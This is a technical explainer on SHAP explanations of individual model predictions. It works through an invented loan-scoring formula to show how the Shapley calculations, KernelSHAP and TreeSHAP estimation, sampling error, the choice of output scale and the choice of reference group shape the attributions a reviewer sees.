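# SHAP Explanations of Individual Predictions: Justifying, Recording and Overriding a Decision

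## What a SHAP explanation says about one prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits one prediction of a machine-learning model into a contribution from each of the model's inputs, which are called features. A feature might be a debt ratio or a blood pressure reading. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and based it on a result from game theory. A feature's contribution, called its SHAP value or attribution, is measured in the unit of the model's output. It is positive if the feature raised the output in this case and negative if the feature lowered it.

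Organisations use SHAP where a model scores cases from a table of data and the score informs a decision about a person. The sequence is much the same in lending, fraud review and clinical risk. The model scores the case, and a threshold turns the score into a recommendation. A reviewer with authority over the decision then accepts the recommendation or overrides it. Weeks or years later, the applicant, an auditor or a court may ask why the decision was made.

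Take an invented loan application. The lender's model gives risk in points:

risk = 5 + 10D + 15L + 20DL

D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 if not. L is 1 if the file contains a late payment. The last term adds 20 points only when both are 1. The form also records short employment, N, but the formula has no term for it, so N never changes the score. This applicant has all three (D = L = N = 1) and scores 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50. The lender refuses applicants who score 20 or more, so the model recommends refusal.

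### Explanation, justification and cause

Suppose the applicant asks why. The answer can concern the model, the decision or the world, and conversations about SHAP slide between these easily.

An explanation of the output describes only the model. It accounts for the difference between the applicant's score of 50 and the score of 5 that an applicant with none of the three marks would get. It can be correct even if the late payment belongs to another customer with the same name, because the model still received L = 1 and added points for it.

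To justify the decision, the lender has to show that the late payment is real, that the law allows the lender to count it, that 20 points is a sensible cutoff, and that nothing else in the file should have led the reviewer to approve the loan. A SHAP explanation can't establish any of this, because it only divides the score into parts.

Causal claims are about the applicant's life, such as that high debt makes this person more likely to default, or that paying some of it off would lower the risk. A model that learned from past loans may give points to a feature that merely accompanies default, and it may even have learned something false. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) built a dataset whose features were unrelated to the answer and let a neural network overfit it. The network was right half the time, no better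 than chance. Their method, a direct ancestor of SHAP, explains what such a model has learned, correct or not, and they regard that as the purpose of an explanation method.

Sheh (2026) makes the same distinction in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a set of slides for American insurance regulators. He counts an explanation that reflects the model but makes no sense in reality as a good explanation of a potentially bad model. His term "justification" can confuse readers, because he uses it for any explanation that holds for one output without predicting what the model will do in other cases. SHAP provides justifications in that sense, but they are much weaker than a defence of the decision on its merits.

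### Shapley's formula

The mathematics behind SHAP began with *A Value for n-Person Games* (Shapley, 1953), which sought to put a value on the prospect of having to play a game. Shapley assumed that players can cooperate, that they can transfer what they win, and that a list of what every possible coalition can win describes the game adequately. He derived a single value for each player from three axioms. Two of these axioms require that renumbering the players doesn't change their shares, and that a player's share in the sum of two games equals the sum of their shares in each (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*).

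Sheh's kayak example shows how Shapley values divide a joint result among contributors. In an hour, Alice can paddle 5 km alone, Bob 4 and Carol 6, but together they cover only 9 km, not the 15 km their solo distances add up to. Alice's contribution depends on who is already in the boat. She adds 5 km to an empty kayak but 2 km to one that holds Bob and Carol. The Shapley value averages each person's contribution over every order in which the three could board, which credits Alice with 3⅙ km, Bob with 2⅙ and Carol with 3⅔.

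For a model with n features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and F is the set of all n features. The sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in S. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 and 0! = 1. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the output when feature i does too. The expression in square brackets is the change in output from adding i to S.

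The fraction in front is a weight equal to the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when the features are put in a random order. The formula is therefore equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when i is added. Lundberg and Lee (2016) also give this procedure in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*.

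The formula uses the model's output with some features absent. A kayak can go out without Bob, but a credit model usually cannot run with the debt field empty, so absent features need substitute values. The loan example takes these from one reference applicant with D = L = N = 0, a method that *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls Baseline Shapley. They can also come from a population of applicants, which generally gives different numbers. The attributions start from the base value, v(∅), which is the output with every feature absent. For this applicant it is 5.

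Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley formula to single predictions. Two general methods already existed, and both masked one feature at a time to see how much the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show the flaw in this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true. The result is still certain to be true when either input is masked, so both inputs appear irrelevant and neither gets credit for the result. The Shapley calculation avoids this problem by considering every subset of inputs. If both values are unknown, the chance of "true" is ¾. Learning that either input is 1 raises the chance to 1. The calculation gives each input ⅛, and these add up to the total increase of ¼.

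In 2017, Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods, including the popular LIME, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They argued that only Shapley's numbers have certain desirable properties, and proposed SHAP values as the common standard that the other methods approximate.

### The applicant's 45 points

The score has to travel from 5 to 50. With three features there are six orders in which to add them.

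| Order of adding | D adds | L adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, N | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| D, N, L | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| N, D, L | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| L, D, N | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| L, N, D | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| N, L, D | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 25 | 0 |

In the top row, adding high debt first raises the score from 5 to 15. Adding the late payment next raises it to 50, because this adds the late payment's own 15 points and the 20-point joint term. When the late payment comes first, the joint term is added with debt instead. On average, high debt adds 20 points, the late payment adds 25 and short employment adds none, for a total of 45.

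Masking one feature at a time would have given the wrong total here too. Removing debt from the full application lowers the score by 30, and removing the late payment lowers it by 35. These sum to 65, which is 20 more than there is to explain, because both figures include the joint term.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the same values in a way that shows what the averaging does. They first find what each feature contributes alone, then what each group contributes beyond its members, and split each group's surplus equally among those members. Debt gets its own 10 points and half of the joint 20, and the late payment gets its own 15 and the other half. They split the surplus equally because it would not exist without every member of the group. This is a reasonable rule, but nothing in the model assigns half of the joint term to debt.

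*Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 is supposed to mean, and counts the lack of an answer against the method. The 20 points attributed to debt in the loan example do have a meaning, though an awkward one. They are the average of two effects, since high debt adds 10 points to an application without a late payment and 30 to an application with one. This applicant has a late payment, so removing the high-debt mark would lower the score by 30 points, not 20.

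The attributions also contain less information than the model. Suppose a second lender uses the formula 5 + 20D + 25L, with no joint term. The same applicant scores 50 and receives the same attributions of 20, 25 and 0. But a person with high debt and no late payment scores 15 with the first lender and 25 with the second, and gets the loan only from the first. The first applicant's SHAP values don't show which of the two formulas a lender uses. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and a four-term formula is simple enough for this to apply. SHAP is useful when the model consists of thousands of decision trees and no one can read it.

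### The properties and the uniqueness theorem

Vendors and researchers often defend SHAP on the ground that it is the only method with the right properties. Lundberg and Lee name three.

Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output for the case, as in 5 + 20 + 25 + 0 = 50. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the original input to get an attribution of zero, so it has little effect when every field on the form has an entry. N gets zero for a different reason. Short employment is present in this application, but adding it never changes the score. Štrumbelj and Kononenko cover this case separately with the dummy axiom.

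Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Some sensible-looking methods break this rule. If the lender divided the joint 20 points in proportion to what each feature adds alone, 10 for debt and 15 for the late payment, debt would get 18 points and the late payment 27, for the same total of 45. If the lender then raised the late payment's own charge from 15 to 25 and kept the joint 20 points, debt's attribution would drop from 18 to about 15.7. Its Shapley value would stay at 20, because debt would still add 10 by itself and 30 after a late payment.

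Lundberg and Lee's 2017 theorem, that only one explanation of the additive form has all three properties, is false as stated. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample in an appendix, and van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), works through it in full. The counterexample is a method that adds features in a single fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. If it always adds debt first, the loan applicant's attributions become 10 for debt and 35 for the late payment. Such a method has all three properties: its attributions add up, absent features get nothing, and van Batenburg proves that it is consistent.

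It lacks symmetry, the requirement that two features which contribute equally in every combination receive equal attributions. In van Batenburg's example, either of two interchangeable features alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and both together raise it to 3. A fixed order gives one of them 2 and the other 1, while Shapley's formula gives each 1.5. Lundberg and Lee relied on a theorem about games that Peyton Young proved in 1985. That theorem includes symmetry, and their own 2016 paper lists it. In 2017 they dropped symmetry as redundant, but their short proof that it follows from the other properties tacitly assumes it. Uniqueness holds once van Batenburg restores symmetry and applies both it and consistency only to the features present in the case.

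The repair leaves every SHAP value unchanged, but it shows where the uniqueness comes from. We choose between a split of 10 and 35 and a split of 20 and 25 by requiring that no feature gain or lose because of its place in the order, which is a requirement of fairness and has nothing to do with loans.

Even in its corrected form, the theorem applies only after someone has fixed v(S) by choosing which output to explain and how to fill in absent features. It gives no guidance on either choice. Sundararajan and Najmi list several published ways of making these choices, find that they give very different results, and conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little strong, since the theorem does rule out other ways of sharing credit among the features once the choices are made. But the mathematics does not justify the phrase "the unique explanation of this prediction".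 Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, reach a similar conclusion by keeping the model fixed and changing the scale of its output. They found that explanations of the probability, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and the accept-or-reject decision differed in which feature was most important and even in the signs of attributions.

It is also disputed whether these properties are the right ones to want. Shapley's axioms concern players who divide winnings. *Feature Importance* objects that importance need not be additive when features interact, as they do in the joint term of the loan model. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider two arguments for the method, its mathematical properties and its fit with what people want from an explanation, and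 find both inadequate. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had claimed that the axioms together ensure that any effect of a feature on the output will appear in its contribution, but *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) disputes that the size of a feature's Shapley value reflects its importance in this way.

Given the reference case, the loan attributions of 20, 25 and 0 are correct despite these objections, and anyone with the model can check them. The objections concern the further step of treating the fair division of 45 points as the reason for the prediction.

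### Reading a waterfall chart

Most people encounter SHAP values as a chart, such as the waterfall plot, which breaks down one prediction. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the chart starts at the bottom with the expected output over the reference data, and each row moves the value up in red or down in blue until it reaches the model's output for the case. The software sorts features by the size of their attributions, according to SHAP's reference page. It shows ten rows by default, and when a model has more features than fit, it groups the smallest at the bottom.

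For the loan applicant, the chart starts at 5. The lowest row, short employment, has no visible bar. Above it, high debt has a red bar from 5 to 25. The top row, the late payment, has a longer red bar from 25 to 50.

The staircase starts at 5, the model's score for the reference case, and ends at 50, its score for the applicant. The step at 25 is not a real output, because this model can only produce 5, 15, 20 or 50. The chart orders its rows by size and does not show the model adding one fact after another. A reviewer who knows that the lender refuses at 20 could easily see the debt bar cross that line and wrongly conclude that debt alone was enough for refusal. An applicant with high debt and nothing else scores 15.

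The colours show only whether a feature raised the score (red) or lowered it (blue), so the reader has to know what a higher score means. A red bar is bad news for the applicant if the model predicts risk, but good news if it predicts repayment.

### One applicant and the whole portfolio

A SHAP explanation of a single case is local. Organisations also want to know which features matter to a model in general. A common way to rank features globally is to average each feature's absolute SHAP values across many cases.

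The local and global rankings of features can differ, even for a model this small. Suppose that of the lender's last 100 applicants, 60 had high debt only, 10 had high debt and a late payment, and 30 had neither, and that all are compared with the same reference case. Debt gets 10 points in each of the 60 cases and 20 in each of the 10, an average of 8 points per applicant. The late payment gets 25 points in each of the 10 cases and nothing in the others, an average of 2.5. Debt is therefore much more important than the late payment across the portfolio, but it ranks second for the applicant with a score of 50.

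A letter that took its reasons from the global ranking would therefore put the wrong feature first for this applicant. This mistake is easy to make because the same software draws both global and single-prediction charts, and some charts show several cases at once. notebook.community's *SHAP Decision Plots*, a copy of the SHAP project's notebook, describes a chart that ranks features by their importance over the plotted cases. That order usually differs from the one for the full dataset.

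Global explanations are useful too, mostly to the people who build and check models. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee stacked many individual explanations from a model of 2,000 decision trees that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Marital status was the strongest predictor. They took this as a hint that many people in the census data had reported a couple's joint income. That is useful to know about the data, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand a single prediction.

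## How SHAP values are calculated

Six orders were enough to divide the loan applicant's 45 points among three features. With 20 features there are more than two quintillion orders. Many of them share intermediate steps, so it is enough to know the model's output for every coalition, or set of features that can be present together. A model with d features has 2^d coalitions, which is 8 for the loan model, 1,048,576 for a model with 20 features and more than a billion for one with 30.

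Each coalition can also require many model runs, because absent features get their values from the reference data. With 20 features and 100 reference cases, the full calculation for one applicant takes about 105 million runs.

Linear models don't have this problem. Lundberg and Lee show that if software fills in absent features without regard to the ones present, each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value minus its reference average. For the lender's formula, 5 + 20D + 25L, debt's attribution is 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. For other models, software samples the coalitions, uses the structure of decision trees, or predicts the attributions with a second model.

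### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper as SHAP values, works with any model that can score a case. It treats the attributions as the coefficients of a linear regression.

1. Draw a number of coalitions at random, typically hundreds or thousands.
2. For each coalition, keep the applicant's own values for the features in it and fill in the rest from the reference data. Run the model on these hybrid cases and average the outputs. The average is v(S).
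3. Fit a regression that predicts v(S) from which features are present. The intercept is the base value and the coefficients are the attributions.

Interventional SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the ones present, while conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given the features present. Both use the same regression, but conditional SHAP also requires modelling how every subset of features depends on the others. Olsen and Jullum (2024) suggest in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* that this extra work is why most software uses the interventional version.

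Coalitions do not all count equally in it. The weight of coalition S is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where the binomial term is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. With three features, a one-feature coalition has weight 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, and a two-feature coalition has weight 2 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3. For the empty coalition and the full one the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. In practice this becomes a pair of constraints: the regression must start at v(∅), and the attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's output and v(∅).

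For the loan applicant, the regression must therefore give exactly 5 with no features and 50 with all three, and fit the other six coalitions as closely as possible, weighting them equally. The solution is 20, 25 and 0, which matches the averages over the six feature orders.

| Features present | Model output | Base value plus attributions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 15 | 25 |
| L | 20 | 30 |
| N | 5 | 5 |
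| D, L | 50 | 50 |
| D, N | 15 | 25 |
| L, N | 20 | 30 |

The fit is 10 points off in four of the six rows. No additive formula can exactly reproduce a model with a joint term. Shapley values give the additive formula with the smallest weighted squared error among those that match the model both when no features are included and when all of them are.

When a model has many features, the weights become very uneven. With 20 features, a single-feature coalition has a weight of 0.05 and a ten-feature coalition about one millionth. But there are 184,756 ten-feature coalitions, so together they still matter. Olsen and Jullum describe how KernelSHAP samples coalitions without listing them all. It picks a coalition size with probability proportional to the total weight of all coalitions of that size, then picks that many features at random. In this example, each draw has about a 15% chance of containing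 one feature and a 3% chance of containing ten.

### Sampling error

Suppose a run on the loan model draws only the coalitions D, L and N, once each. The regression then gives debt 16⅔ points, the late payment 21⅔ and short employment 6⅔. These add up to 45 because KernelSHAP forces them to, but nothing in the model's formula accounts for the 6⅔ points given to short employment. Checking that the attributions add up is a common test of a SHAP explanation, but it cannot detect sampling error in KernelSHAP.

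A run that draws only the three two-feature coalitions errs in the opposite direction, giving 23⅓, 28⅓ and −6⅔. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) proposed a remedy that uses this symmetry. Whenever the algorithm draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains the features that the first one leaves out. In the loan model, any two such pairs give exactly 20, 25 and 0.

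For larger models, pairing greatly reduces the error but still leaves some. Covert and Lee compared how many samples each version needed for the same accuracy, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed about 13 times as many as the paired version on census income data, 7 times as many on bank marketing, 14 on German credit and 2.5 on breast cancer, an average of 9. *Shapley Values* (2025) gives a later proof that pairing helps KernelSHAP, and an example in which just 256 samples produce very accurate estimates on average.

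Covert and Lee also ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one census prediction and found that almost all of its error was random scatter around the right answer, with hardly any systematic bias. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. They built a provably unbiased version, but it was far worse in practice. On the German credit dataset, it needed more than 17,000 times as many samples as paired KernelSHAP. Even with pairing, it needed 422 times as many.

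Olsen and Jullum found another source of noise in the weights. Standard KernelSHAP weights a coalition by how often the algorithm draws it, so a coalition drawn twice by chance gets double the weight of one drawn once. Olsen and Jullum keep the sampled coalitions but calculate the weights with a formula. In their simulations, the best version of their method matched the accuracy of the SHAP Python library with 5–50% fewer coalitions.

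### Repeated runs and the top-ranked feature

People who read SHAP explanations often care more about how the features rank than about the exact SHAP values. To test how stable the ranking is, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, took 40 cases from each of five datasets and explained every case 50 times, with 1,000 coalitions per run. For a neural network on the German credit data, which has 20 features, the features moved a combined total of about 60 places between two runs on average, or about three places each. Features with attributions near zero, however, can swap places without much consequence.

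Their remedy reduced the total to about 20. It approximates the model with a simpler one whose exact Shapley values are known, and runs the same coalitions through both. It then uses the error in the simpler model's estimate to gauge the likely error in the real estimate, and corrects for it. The gain depends on how well a smooth approximation fits the model. On German credit, the variance fell by 55–87% for neural networks but only 14–24% for random forests, whose outputs change in steps.

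In a second paper, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed a test of whether the top-ranked feature really has the largest attribution or came first by chance. They applied it to 30 cases from each of five datasets. On German credit, the test failed to confirm the top feature in more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% significance level. It confirmed the top six ranks in one case, but only one rank or none in many others.

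In a quarter of cases, the noise was too large to settle which feature belongs first. That share is not the rate at which the top feature changes between runs, because the chance of a swap depends on the gap between the features. Suppose a larger model gives a late payment 25 points and debt 20, each with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 4% of runs will put debt first. With standard errors of 4 points, about 19% will.

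More sampling can settle the order of the features, but it takes longer when their values are close. Separating two features that are 1 point apart takes 25 times as many samples as separating two that are 5 points apart, according to Goldwasser and Hooker's formula. Their two algorithms keep sampling until a test confirms the leading features, and they correct for repeated testing. The algorithm based on KernelSHAP failed to confirm the full order of the top five features in nine out of ten settings. If the lender reaches its sampling limit before the order is clear, it should report the features as tied.

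### An interval for each value

The original KernelSHAP gives a single number per feature, with no estimate of its error. The simplest way to estimate the error is to run the explanation many times with different random seeds and take the standard deviation of each attribution. This multiplies the computation, so several methods estimate the error from a single run. The bootstrap resamples the existing coalitions with replacement, refits the regression each time and measures how much the coefficients vary, all without running the model again. Goldwasser and Hooker found that it agreed closely with a formula from least-squares regression that needs less computation. Covert and Lee had suggested splitting the samples into groups and comparing the groups' estimates, but in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments this occasionally gave very inaccurate variances.

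A 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For an attribution of 25 points with a standard error of 1.5, the interval is 22.1 to 27.9. Covert and Lee also give a rule for stopping sampling once the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If those attributions were 25 and 0 points, sampling would stop once the largest standard error fell below 0.25 points.

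The interval covers only random sampling error. It will be just as narrow if the lender has picked a poor reference group or if the model is wrong about the applicant.

### TreeSHAP

Many credit and fraud models add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. TreeSHAP explains these models without sampling coalitions. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) developed it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, partly because Saabas's existing method for trees lacks consistency. That method follows a case down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output at that point.

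One example is a tree that predicts disease risk from fever and cough, splitting on fever first. If each feature is credited with the change in the prediction at its split, a patient with both symptoms gets 20 points for fever and 40 for cough. If the model changes so that a cough also adds 10 points by itself, the tree splits on cough first, and cough's credit drops to 25. TreeSHAP averages over both orders, so cough's attribution rises from 30 to 35.

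TreeSHAP is fast because a case passes only a few splits on its way to a leaf, the end point that holds the tree's output. Features that aren't on the path to a leaf don't affect whether a coalition reaches it. The algorithm goes down each tree once and records at every split what proportion of coalitions would reach it. It keeps a separate tally for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size. At a leaf, the tallies determine how much of the leaf's output is attributed to each feature on the path. A feature's attribution for the whole model is the sum of its attributions from each tree.

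For T trees with at most L leaves each, M features and a maximum depth of D splits, the number of steps falls from the order of TL2^M to TLD². With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, it falls from about 10³⁶ to about 10⁸. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) made exact tree explanations the basis of TreeExplainer, a larger toolkit that combines many such explanations to describe a whole model.

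"Exact" here means free of sampling error, given a rule for handling absent features. TreeSHAP has two such rules. The path-dependent version follows both branches at a split on an absent feature and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The interventional version fills in absent features from a reference dataset, as KernelSHAP normally does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

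The path-dependent and interventional versions can give different outputs for the same tree and data. Suppose the lender writes its formula as a tree that splits on debt first, and uses its last 100 applicants as both the training cases and the reference data. Of these applicants, 60 had high debt only, 10 had high debt and a late payment, and 30 had neither. To calculate the output when only the high debt is known, the path-dependent version follows the high-debt branch, where 10 of the 70 applicants had a late payment, and gets (60 × 15 + 10 × 50) / 70 = 20. The interventional version gives all 100 applicants high debt and keeps their late-payment entries unchanged, so it gets (90 × 15 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 18.5.

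Repeating this for every coalition gives the following attributions for the applicant who scores 50. The base value is now the average score of the 100 applicants, and short employment gets zero throughout.

| Version | Base value | High debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 15.5 | 6 | 28.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on debt first | 15.5 | 6.75 | 27.75 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on late payment first | 15.5 | 1.5 | 33 |

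The last two rows use the same formula and applicants and differ only in the layout of the tree, yet debt's attribution drops by more than three-quarters. Lundberg and colleagues describe the path-dependent calculation as an estimate of the average output given the features present. Among the applicants with a late payment, that average is 50, since all ten also had high debt. The tree that splits on late payments first gives 50, but the tree that splits on debt first gives 41. A lender that uses path-dependent values therefore can't assume that two models with identical outputs will produce identical explanations.

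### Amortised estimation

Some fraud systems have only milliseconds to explain a case. Amortised estimation does most of the computation in advance, by training a second model that takes a case's features and outputs all its attributions at once. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, used such a model in a study of fraud analysts. They trained it to minimise KernelSHAP's weighted regression error, averaged over many cases, under the constraint that the attributions add up. Training requires only the scoring model's output for coalitions of features, not finished SHAP explanations as examples.

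The second model adds its own error. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared its attributions with those from KernelSHAP runs that used many samples. On average across their datasets and scoring models, the top feature matched in 80% of cases for interventional values and 63% for conditional values. The top three features overlapped by 84% and 72%, respectively.

They describe the agreement as high, and it may be good enough for comparing versions of SHAP over thousands of cases. But a lender that took its main reason from the second model would name a different feature from KernelSHAP about one time in five, even with interventional values. Some of these disagreements are probably near-ties.

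Rerunning the explanation won't reveal this error, because the second model returns the same attributions every time. The lender has to check a sample of cases against KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP and retrain the second model whenever the scoring model changes.

### Log-odds, probability and points

All of these methods explain whichever model output the user chooses. Many models that predict a yes-or-no outcome first calculate log-odds, z, and then convert them to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). SHAP can explain either number, but the attributions will differ between the two.

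Suppose the log-odds start at −2 and two features contribute +1 each. The probability starts at 11.9%, rises to 26.9% with one feature and reaches 50% with both. The contributions are equal in log-odds, but the first feature added raises the probability by 15 percentage points and the second by 23. SHAP values calculated directly on the probability are averages over both orders, so each feature gets 19 percentage points. The same +1 adds only 7 percentage points when the log-odds go from 2 to 3, raising the probability from 88.1% to 95.3%. Log-odds contributions therefore can't be converted to percentage points at a fixed rate in a reason statement.

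The base value doesn't convert from log-odds to probability either. If a reference group has two applicants with log-odds of −4 and 0, their average log-odds is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 11.9%, but their average probability is 25.9%. An applicant with log-odds of −1.5 has a probability of 18.2%, which is above the base value in log-odds but below it in probability. The applicant's attributions therefore add up to a positive number in log-odds and a negative number in probability. Differences like this help to explain why Kumar and Chandran found that attributions could change sign with the scale.

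Points are safer if they are a linear function of the log-odds, because the conversion then multiplies every attribution by the same constant and keeps their ranking. Explaining the decision instead of the score changes the attributions much more. This example counts refusal as 1 and approval as 0, and again compares the applicant with the single reference applicant. The late payment alone gives a score of 20, which is enough for refusal, and high debt alone gives 15, which is not. Adding high debt doesn't change the decision whether it is added first or second, so the late payment's attribution is 1 and debt's is 0, although debt had 20 of the 45 points on the points scale.

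### Settings that fix a SHAP value

Another analyst can reproduce a SHAP value only by using the original settings, so the lender has to keep those settings with the decision record.

| Setting | What it includes | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and case | Exact model version; the inputs after any conversion | A category such as month often becomes several yes-or-no columns, whose attributions someone must add up |
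| Output | Points, log-odds, probability or decision | Debt gets 20 of 45 points, but none of the decision |
| Reference data | The actual rows, not only a description of the group | The base value is 5 with one reference applicant and 15.5 with the last 100 |
| Rule for absent features | Interventional, conditional or path-dependent; for path-dependent values, the trees and their training counts | Debt gets 6, 6.75 or 1.5 points from the same 100 applicants |
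| Algorithm | Software version, pairing, weighting and any penalty in the regression | Covert and Lee note that the SHAP software allows a penalty term, which changes the coefficients |
| Sampling | Number of coalitions and random seed | Each new draw gives slightly different values |
| Second model, if there is one | Its exact version | Retraining it can change every attribution |

Fixing the seed makes a sampled value repeatable but not more accurate. If a seed draws only the loan model's three single-feature coalitions, every rerun with that seed will assign 6⅔ points to short employment. To check whether a value is stable, the analyst has to rerun the calculation with different seeds.

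## How the comparison group changes the explanation

The loan applicant scores 45 points higher than a reference applicant who has none of the three marks and scores 5. High debt accounts for 20 of those points and the late payment for 25.

If we instead compare her with someone who has a late payment but low debt and scores 20, only 30 points need explaining. SHAP attributes all 30 to her high debt and 0 to her late payment, because both applicants have a late payment. Both calculations are correct and use the same model and application, but the first explains why she scored 50 rather than 5, and the second explains why she scored 50 rather than 20.

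A lender that wanted to keep the late payment out of its explanation could therefore do so just by choosing the second reference applicant.

### Five rules for absent features

The versions of SHAP in the table below all use Shapley's formula but differ in v(S), because each has its own rule for filling in absent features. Here f is the model, x is the applicant's case, and S̄ is the set of absent features. Lowercase r is one chosen reference case, R is a random case from the reference data, X is a random case from the population, and E means average.

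| Version | Value function v(S) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ | Why this score and not the score of case r? |
| Interventional | $E[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})]$ | Why this score and not the average score in the reference data? |
| Outcome-restricted | $E[f(x_S, R_{\bar S}) \mid f(R) \in Y]$ | Why this score and not the average among cases with outcome Y, such as approval? |
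| Conditional | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | How does the expected score change as someone learns each fact about the applicant? |
| Causal | $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | How would the expected score change if someone brought each fact about? |

Interventional SHAP takes all the absent features together from each reference case. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that this breaks the link between present and absent features but keeps the links among the absent ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list a variant that draws each absent feature separately. For the lender's last 100 applicants, this variant would lower the base value from 15.5 to 14.9, because it would combine high debt with a late payment less often than they occur together in the real files.

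The outcome-restricted version works the same way but uses only reference cases with a chosen result. Conditional SHAP uses only cases that match the applicant on the features present. The "do" in the causal version is computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside rather than observing it. For example, observing a low barometer reading makes rain more likely, but forcing the needle down does not.

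### An average of separate comparisons

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a new population. Half of its members have high debt and half have a late payment, and the two are independent. Short employment and late payments always occur together, so N = L in every file. That leaves four equally common kinds of applicant, and comparing the applicant with each kind gives a separate explanation of the score of 50.

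| Reference applicant | Score | High debt | Late payment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 5 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| High debt only | 15 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Late payment and short employment | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 22.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 0 |

The bottom row is the interventional explanation. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that interventional attributions are always the average of the attributions against each reference case. The late payment's 15 points are the average of 25, 35 and two zeros, but no single comparison gives 15, and no applicant scores 22.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and that an average may not be something that could have happened.

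An average can also hide a large effect. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals because positive and negative values cancelled out, but it had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the separate comparisons. They recommend checking the spread before relying on the average, and sort reference cases into clusters that give similar explanations.

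Attributions also depend on how common a feature is in the reference data. If 90% of the population had late payments instead of half, the late payment's attribution would drop from 15 points to 3, and debt's would rise to 14.5. A lender that specialises in people with poor credit histories could therefore refuse applicants largely for late payments while late payments barely appear in its explanations. Merrick and Taly consider this a flaw, because the model still treats the feature the same way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think it makes sense, since a common value does little to explain why a case departs from the average. They are right if the aim is to explain that departure, but someone who has just been refused a loan probably has a different comparison in mind.

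She more likely wants to know how she differs from the applicants who were approved. The lender approves scores below 20, which in this population are the scores of applicants with no marks or with high debt only. With these two groups as the comparison, the base value is 10, and SHAP attributes 30 of her extra 40 points to the late payment and 10 to debt.

Merrick and Taly tried the same restriction on loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. Their five-feature model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, too high for approval. When the borrower was compared with all applications, recently opened accounts got an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all rounded to zero. With only accepted applications as the comparison group, recently opened accounts got 0.11 and the other three features got 0.02 or 0.03 each. Recently opened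 accounts remained the main reason, but those three features, which had seemed irrelevant, became part of the explanation.

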